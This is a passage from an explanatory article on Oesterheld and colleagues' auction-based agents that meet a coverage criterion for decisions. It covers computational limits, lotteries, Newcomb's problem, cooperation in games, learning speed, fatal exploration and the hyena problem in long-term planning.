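2. It promises 1 in infinitely many rounds when the agent's estimate is lower, so the agent rejects it infinitely often.
3. In those rounds, the agent never takes the option it recommends, so none of them can be in a test set. In the other rounds it promises 0, so tests can't lower its record.
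4. Its record is never negative, and the agent doesn't cover it.

The same argument shows that no computable agent can cover all computable hypotheses, except in trivial cases such as when every decision has only one option. Putnam's argument about forecasters has the same form. Theorem 1 is consistent with this because it requires a program that lists the pool, and no program can list all the computable hypotheses without including some that never give an answer.

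The auction can't include the diagonal hypothesis. If the hypothesis entered with a wealth of 1, it would bid 1 and could win. The agent would then have to take the option the hypothesis recommended, which is by definition one the agent doesn't take. In practice, the calculation would never finish, because the agent and the hypothesis would each have to run the other first.

### How much extra computation the agent needs

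The agent therefore has to be slower than the hypotheses it covers, and a constant factor isn't enough. Suppose the budget is *t*² steps and the agent always finishes within 4*t*². A diagonal hypothesis could rerun the agent in slightly more than 4*t*² steps, which is still a constant multiple of the budget. To avoid this, the ratio of the agent's running time to the budget must grow without bound.

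According to Theorem 1, the auction can run within a constant multiple of *g*(*t*)*q*(*t*), where *q* is any function that grows without limit and that a program can compute within the budget. Such a function can grow extremely slowly. For example, the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of *t* is 4 in round 65,536 and only 6 after 18 billion billion rounds.

The agent needs this little computation because it leaves most of the pool out of the early auctions. A hypothesis with no money can't outbid one that has some, so the agent doesn't need to run it before its first allowance. The agent can start the hypotheses one at a time, at increasingly long intervals. A hypothesis that starts late still receives an infinite total allowance, because the sum of 1/*t* is infinite from any starting point.

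In each round, the agent runs the active hypotheses, finds the highest bid and updates the accounts. The total running time is roughly the number of active hypotheses times the running time of the slowest. If *q*(*t*) is 4, the agent can run four hypotheses that use *t*² steps each, or two that use 2*t*². A slower schedule shortens each round, but the agent may then take longer to start considering a good hypothesis.

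### The auction compared with fixed-point prices

The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues needs far more computation than the auction, because it has to search for a set of balancing prices, while the agent in the auction only has to pick the largest bid. Filan recalled hearing that the published logical inductor algorithm takes something like 2 to the power of 2<sup>*x*</sup> steps.

The difference is small when there is only one price to set, because repeated halving finds that price quickly, as *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) also notes. Setting many prices at once is much harder, and a better search method is unlikely to help in every case.

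Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, give evidence for this by turning a forecaster into a method for solving games. They consider deterministic forecasters that must pass continuous tests of calibration, which is also what defensive forecasting provides. Their method works as follows:

1. In each round, the forecaster announces probabilities for the moves of two players in a game.
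2. Each player makes a nearly best reply to the forecast of the other's move, smoothed so that it changes continuously with the forecast.
3. The forecaster observes the moves and makes its next forecast.
4. If the forecaster is calibrated, its forecasts must come close to matching the players' replies. Each player is then replying almost optimally to what the other really does, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

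A forecaster of this kind whose total computing time was polynomial in both the number of outcomes and the required precision would therefore give a fast way to find approximate equilibria. With the help of randomness, it would also solve every problem in a large class called PPAD in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't apply directly to markets in mathematical statements, but it suggests that the brute-force search Garrabrant and colleagues chose for their proof isn't the only reason balancing many prices takes so much computation.

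Randomization makes the problem easier. *Defensive Generation* (2026) replaces the single set of balancing prices with a probability distribution over forecasts, and requires the balance condition to hold only on average over that distribution. An algorithm based on regret minimization can find such a distribution in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

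In an interview with Oesterheld, Filan suggested getting probabilities from the agent by treating each forecast as a decision, with a hundred options every day, one for each percentage. Oesterheld replied that this works in theory but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the agent has to name the highest price it would pay for a ticket on a fair coin. It will learn to say one half in nearly every round, but it has to keep testing hypotheses that recommend other prices, so it will also name every other price infinitely often. By contrast, a logical inductor's probabilities for a fixed sentence converge.

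### Auctions for longer plans

The auction is designed for an agent that cares only about the current round. Oesterheld told Filan that one could try to extend it to agents that also value later rewards. Hypotheses would bid on the total future reward, with distant rewards counting for less, and the agent would pay the winner gradually as the rewards arrived. But a hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 steps might lose an auction halfway through to one that makes an absurd promise, so it would have to lower its bids.

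*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers letting a hypothesis buy control of a series of actions, along with the right to the reward at the end. If the owner never has to sell, a hypothesis that starts rich can buy long stretches of time at low prices and use the steady income to keep its rivals out.

Forcing the owner to sell to any higher bidder causes a different problem. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3, which is 15 after heads and 5 after tails. The expected reward is 10, so a sensible hypothesis pays up to 10 for the right to it. After heads, a second hypothesis, the "hyena", offers slightly more than 10 and takes the 15. After tails, it offers nothing. The first hypothesis therefore gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it can no longer afford to bid 10. The agent might then choose a different action with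 an expected reward of only 9.

Bids that depend on the result of the coin toss would solve this problem. But each hypothesis would then have to model many details that don't affect the expected reward, which is all it needs to choose the best action.

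## What coverage guarantees and what it leaves open

An agent that meets the coverage criterion learns to earn at least as much as any payoff that a fast program can find and guarantee. Many options guarantee very little, so Oesterheld and colleagues also prove results for options with unpredictable payoffs and for games between two agents that both meet the criterion. The results are much stronger for cooperation than for conflict, and in penny matching against a perfect predictor they guarantee the agent nothing.

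### Lotteries

Suppose that one option in each round is a lottery, whose reward comes from a fresh random draw, and that a fast program can identify it and calculate its mean, μ<sub>t</sub>. An agent that covers all sufficiently fast hypotheses then earns, in the long run and with probability 1, at least the average of μ<sub>t</sub>. The proof adapts the one for guaranteed payoffs:

1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends the lottery and promises slightly less than its mean, μ<sub>t</sub> − ε, or 0 if that would be negative.
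2. If the agent rejects this hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test it infinitely often. Rounds with a promise of 0 never help the agent to cover a hypothesis, so we can leave them out of the test set.
3. By the law of large numbers, the rewards in the remaining tests exceed the promises by ε on average. The record therefore rises without limit, when coverage requires it to fall.
4. So the agent rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on its estimate is at least μ<sub>t</sub> − ε.
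5. This holds for every positive ε, however small. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must be at least the average of the means.

For example, suppose a machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 in odd rounds and 0.2 in even rounds, and the alternative is a sure 0.5. The sure amount is a lottery with one outcome, so we can apply the theorem to whichever option has the higher mean. The agent must average at least 0.65, since the higher mean is 0.8 in odd rounds and 0.5 in even rounds. It learns to choose as if maximizing expected value, although the criterion doesn't refer to probabilities.

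### Digits that only look random

The digits of π are fixed, so the law of large numbers doesn't apply to them. Oesterheld and colleagues use a definition of randomness that goes back to Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church. A sequence is random with given means if no computable rule can select, in advance, infinitely many rounds whose average differs from those means. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... averages 1/2, but it isn't random because the rule "take the even rounds" selects only ones. A rule may use any information available before the round, including hints in the descriptions of the options.

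The theorem's version considers only rules that run within a time limit. If an option's payoffs are random in this sense and a fast program can compute their means, the agent again learns to earn at least the average of those means.

The time limit has to be the agent's own, which is longer than the hypotheses' limit, because the agent's choice of test rounds is itself a selection rule. An agent that could predict digits its hypotheses couldn't might test "take the digit" only when the digit was 0. Its extra computing power would then let it earn less without violating the criterion.

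Oesterheld and colleagues note that this definition of randomness is generally considered weak, which means the theorem applies to more sequences. They also prove a version for Claus Peter Schnorr's definition, which requires that no fast betting strategy can multiply its capital without limit by betting on the bits at even odds. Suppose an agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis that recommends such a bit and promises 0.45. The hypothesis's record at the rejections must fall without limit, so at those times fewer than 45 per cent of the tested bits have been ones. A bettor who staked a tenth of their capital on 0 in each test round would have multiplied it by at least 150 after 1,000 tests. Their gains would have no limit, so the bits would not be random by Schnorr's definition.

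### One box or two

The theorem on guaranteed payoffs also covers Newcomb's problem if the agent is deterministic and the predictor runs a copy of its program. Dividing the amounts by $1,001,000, the largest possible payoff, makes taking one box worth 0.999 and taking both worth 0.001. The agent must average at least 0.999, so it takes one box in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis might recommend taking both boxes and promise 1 because the million is supposedly already in place. Each time the agent tests this hypothesis, it receives only 0.001, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.999.

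If the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, taking one box is a lottery with a mean of about 0.989, and taking both has a mean of about 0.011. The agent again learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that agents of this kind generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends in such problems. They know of no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign the conditional probabilities that the evidential rule needs. Their agent does not need these probabilities because it learns from the rewards it receives.

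The result depends on a predictor that can foresee the agent's tests. Suppose instead that the predictor puts the million in the box whenever the agent has taken only one box in most past rounds. While the agent's record is good, taking both boxes pays 1, and a fast hypothesis can compute this. Once the record is bad, the opaque box is empty, and taking both boxes still pays 0.001 more than taking one. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, the agent must therefore take both boxes in almost every round, and its average reward falls to 0.001. It could have averaged 0.999 by always taking one box, but the criterion doesn't account for how a choice affects later predictions.

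### Cooperation between two agents

When two agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment. An agent's pure maximin payoff is the highest payoff it can guarantee by choosing a single option, whatever the other agent does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore guarantees only 0 and defecting guarantees 0.2, so the pure maximin payoff is 0.2.

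Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents can meet the criterion while the frequencies of their moves come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each more than its pure maximin payoff. Such patterns include mutual cooperation, and also a mixture of 99 per cent mutual defection and 1 per cent mutual cooperation, which gives each agent a payoff of 0.204. Conversely, each agent gets at least its pure maximin payoff in the long run, provided its pool contains the hypotheses that always recommend the same option.

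The proof constructs two agents. In most rounds they follow an agreed plan and test nothing. In the other rounds, one agent tests its hypotheses about a particular move, and the other gives the reply that is worst for the tester. The table applies this method to the prisoner's dilemma with illustrative figures.

| Type of round | Share of rounds | First agent | Second agent | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
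| Agreed plan | 92% | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| First agent tests cooperating | 2% | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 1 |
| First agent tests defecting | 2% | Defects | Defects | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Second agent tests cooperating | 2% | Defects | Cooperates | 1 and 0 |
| Second agent tests defecting | 2% | Defects | Defects | 0.2 and 0.2 |

Each agent earns 0.58 on average. Suppose both always estimate 0.3. They don't overestimate, and they reject only hypotheses that promise more than 0.3. Testing such a hypothesis yields at most 0.2, so each test lowers its record by more than 0.1. The agents choose the type of round at random, or by a method that looks random to the hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could make its high promises only in rounds that follow the agreed plan, when neither agent would test it.

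The method works because the tests are unrepresentative. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 would earn 1 in any round of the agreed plan, but the agents never test it in those rounds. Even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises a realistic 0.5 gets a bad record, because each agent tests it only when the other defects. The theorem therefore shows that the criterion is compatible with cooperation, not that ordinary agents would cooperate.

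Folk theorems in game theory give similar results for players who meet repeatedly and cooperate for fear of later punishment. Fear of punishment can't explain cooperation here, because these agents ignore how their choices affect later rounds. A regret minimizer couldn't sustain cooperation in this setting. Defecting always yields at least 0.2 more than cooperating against the same move, so regret vanishes only if the player almost always defects.

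### Copies and near copies

Two exact copies of an agent cooperate without any special construction. If both are deterministic and see the same information, they always make the same move, so each gets a reward of 0.6 for cooperating and 0.2 for defecting. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, each must average 0.6. A hypothesis might recommend defecting and promise 1, the reward for defecting while the other agent cooperates. But whenever it wins the auction in one agent, its counterpart wins in the other, so both defect and get 0.2.

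Small differences between the agents can undo this. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagined a hypothesis whose choice to defect depends on a pixel in its view of a wall. If the other agent sees a different wall, the hypothesis can defect in rounds when the other agent cooperates. It then receives 1, so it can bid more than the 0.6 that a truthful cooperative hypothesis promises. The same can happen in the other agent, and then both end up defecting.

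Oesterheld said that in his experiments the agents generally learned to defect. The hypotheses were relatively simple, and none tried to coordinate with hypotheses in the other agent. He was unsure whether cooperation could arise naturally without tuning the two auctions to be exact copies. He mentioned letting hypotheses request tests at particular times, so that cooperative hypotheses in both agents could be tested together. Different versions of the paper also reach different conclusions about games. In one version, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium under certain assumptions, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect.

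### The gap in penny matching

In penny matching, a guarantee of the pure maximin payoff is worthless. Whichever face the agent lays, the opponent may lay the same one, so this payoff is 0, the lowest possible reward. An unpredictable coin toss would secure 1/2.

An agent can fully meet the coverage criterion and still lose every round to an opponent that has a copy of its program. If the agent runs the auction, its estimates can't add up to more than the hypotheses' total allowances, so it soon expects almost no reward from each round.

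The agent can also do badly against an opponent that has no copy of it. The theorem on games allows two agents to settle into a pattern where one wins about 10 per cent of the rounds and the other 90 per cent, because both get more than 0. The losing agent could have secured 50 per cent by tossing a coin.

The criterion's guarantee here depends on which side can compute the other. If the opponent is a deterministic program that a fast hypothesis can run, the hypothesis can compute the opponent's face and recommend the other one. This guarantees a reward of 1, so the agent learns to win almost every round. If the opponent runs the agent, no hypothesis can do the same calculation in time, and the guarantee falls to 0.

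A private coin closes the gap if "toss the coin" is one of the agent's options, because that option is a lottery with a mean of 1/2. By the theorem on lotteries, the agent then learns to win at least half the rounds. Adding other mixtures can help even more. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer with two coins, a regret minimizer ends up with an average reward of 1/2. If the options include "take the sure option with probability 3/4", that mixture is a lottery with a mean of 9/16, and the agent must earn at least that much.

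The criterion doesn't require agents to randomize. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether, when two agents that meet it play each other repeatedly, their move frequencies converge to an equilibrium in which players randomize. In penny matching, convergence would mean that each player shows heads half the time and wins half the time.

### How long the agent takes to learn

All these guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent could choose at random for a million rounds, only then start the auction, and still meet the criterion.

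As Oesterheld told Filan, how fast the agent learns depends partly on how long it takes to explore the hypothesis it needs. Suppose the agent must decide in each round whether a network contains three points all connected to one another. A simple program can answer by checking every group of three, but the agent can't benefit from the program until the program has enough money to win an auction. Larger allowances shorten the wait but also pay for more tests of bad hypotheses.

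The trade-off is steep. The two conditions on allowances permit 1/(√*t* × *i*²) as well as the published 1/(*t* × *i*²). The table shows roughly how many rounds a hypothesis with no other income would need before it could bid 1/2, and how much the agent could overestimate as a result.

| | Allowance 1/(*t* × *i*²) | Allowance 1/(√*t* × *i*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 3 can bid 1/2 | After 50 rounds | After 9 rounds |
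| Hypothesis 5 can bid 1/2 | After 150,000 rounds | After 50 rounds |
| Hypothesis 10 can bid 1/2 | After 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds | After 660 rounds |
| Limit on overestimation per round, first million rounds | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

A designer who expects useful hypotheses far down the list might well prefer the second schedule, even though its limit on overestimation is more than 100 times as high.

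Luck causes a further delay. Suppose a hypothesis recommends a bet on a fair coin and promises 0.4. After 25 tests, its expected record and the standard deviation are both 2.5, so its record could easily still be negative. If it promises 0.49, the expected record takes 2,500 tests to equal the standard deviation. The agent therefore takes much longer to learn that a bet is worth nearly 1/2 than to learn that it is worth at least 0.4.

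Oesterheld and colleagues present a tradeoff in which their agents behave reasonably only in the limit but can be built by a general method. They compare their approach with bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A program is boundedly optimal if it performs best among all the programs in some limited set, so the standard applies from the first round. But finding that program is hard in general, and the designer has to do it instead of the agent. If the environment can predict the designer, the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent.

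### Mistakes the agent can't undo

An agent can test rejected hypotheses so rarely that the tests barely lower its average reward, as long as each test loses it only one round's reward. But Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that an agent with a completely disastrous hypothesis in its pool will occasionally make the disastrous decision.

In a large pool of hypotheses, this applies to almost anything the agent could do. For any option that recurs and that a fast program can recognize, some hypothesis recommends it and promises a reward of 1. If the option destroys the agent, the agent does not survive the first test.

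*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result for agents that plan ahead. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its prospects approach the best possible ones in every environment it considers. Such an agent must "try everything" infinitely often, since an untried course of action might be better. As a result, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the power to destroy itself.

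The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't guarantee the agent near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that recognized such a guarantee could stop exploring. The coverage criterion has the same exception. An agent that correctly expects a reward of 1 in every round never rejects a hypothesis, so it has none to test.

An agent can make a fatal mistake and still meet the criterion. If one choice reduces every later reward to 0, no option guarantees more than 0 from then on, and the theorem on guaranteed payoffs requires no more than that. The agent can lower its estimates to match and keep meeting the criterion indefinitely.

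Rare tests protect the agent if each one carries only a small risk. Suppose an option gives no reward and has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent then has about an even chance of surviving 69 tests. Suppose also that every hypothesis except the first recommends this option, and that the first always bids about 1/2 for a safe alternative, so each test costs the others about 1/2. With the published allowances, they would need about 10<sup>28</sup> rounds to pay for 69 tests. With the faster schedule in the table, they would need little more than 1,000, so speeding up learning also exposes the agent to danger sooner.

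If a single test is certain to be fatal, no testing schedule helps. The designer could remove the option before the agent sees it, since the criterion applies only to the options available to the agent. But the designer would have to know in advance which options are fatal, and the agent can't safely learn this for itself.

### Rewards in later rounds

The criterion counts only the reward of the current round. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a blue box that yields a high reward at once and low rewards for the next 1,000 rounds. Suppose the blue box gives 1, after which every option gives 0.1 for 1,000 rounds before the blue box becomes available again. A red box gives 0.6 and does not affect later rewards. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the blue box whenever it can, and averages about 0.1 instead of the 0.6 it would get by always taking the red box. The theorem on guaranteed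 payoffs still holds, because no option guarantees more than 0.1 during the poor rounds.

If the task regularly restarts, the designer can treat each episode as one decision. In a game of ten moves with a reward at the end, a hypothesis would recommend a plan for all ten moves and promise the final reward. The existing theorems then apply unchanged, although the agent gets only one result to learn from per ten moves.

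A process that never restarts needs a different auction, such as the one Oesterheld suggested, in which hypotheses bid on discounted future reward. He hadn't analysed it in detail, but the risk of being outbid partway through could put multi-step plans at a disadvantage. Suppose a plan brings a reward of 10 but requires winning 50 auctions in a row, and each time there is a 1 per cent chance that an absurd bid interrupts it. The plan then succeeds with a probability of about 0.61. If an interrupted plan is worth nothing, the hypothesis can bid only about 6.1 without expecting a loss, and may lose to a single action worth 7. Interruptions by hypotheses funded only by allowances should become rarer over time, because the allowance per round shrinks, but a rival that has made profits elsewhere can still interrupt a plan.

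### The forced-sale problem

A natural remedy is to sell a series of actions as a package. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that combinatorial auctions, in which bidders compete for packages, could let an agent optimize across decisions. But if a rival can later force the owner of a package to sell it, good plans look worse than they are.

In the example from *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a contract pays 15 after heads and 5 after tails. The "hyena" buys it for just over 10 after heads, so its owner gets only about 7.5 on average.

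The fall continues past 7.5 if the price of a forced sale depends on what the owner paid. An owner who paid 7.5 has to accept an offer just above 7.5 after heads, so the contract is worth even less to them. The table repeats this calculation, ignoring the small premium the hyena pays.

| Price the owner paid | Owner receives after heads | Owner receives after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
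| 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | 6.25 | 5 | 5.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The owner breaks even only at a price of 5, the worst outcome. The agent might therefore prefer an action with a sure reward of 6 to one worth 10 on average, even though the sensible hypothesis valued both correctly.

Competition between hyenas would help. If two of them base their bids on how the coin landed and can each afford 15, they bid the price up towards 15 after heads. The original owner then receives about 15 after heads and 5 after tails, so it can again afford to pay 10. But this requires at least two rich hypotheses that follow every such coin toss, and these may not exist early in the auction.

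*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* tentatively suggests a separate prediction market to forecast events such as the coin toss. Bidders could then use its forecasts instead of each modeling the coin. The designer would have to reward accuracy on questions that matter to the agent's choices, because otherwise the market might become accurate about irrelevant things. But if the designer ties the market too closely to the auction, the five-and-ten problem can return, because bets on untaken actions would never settle.
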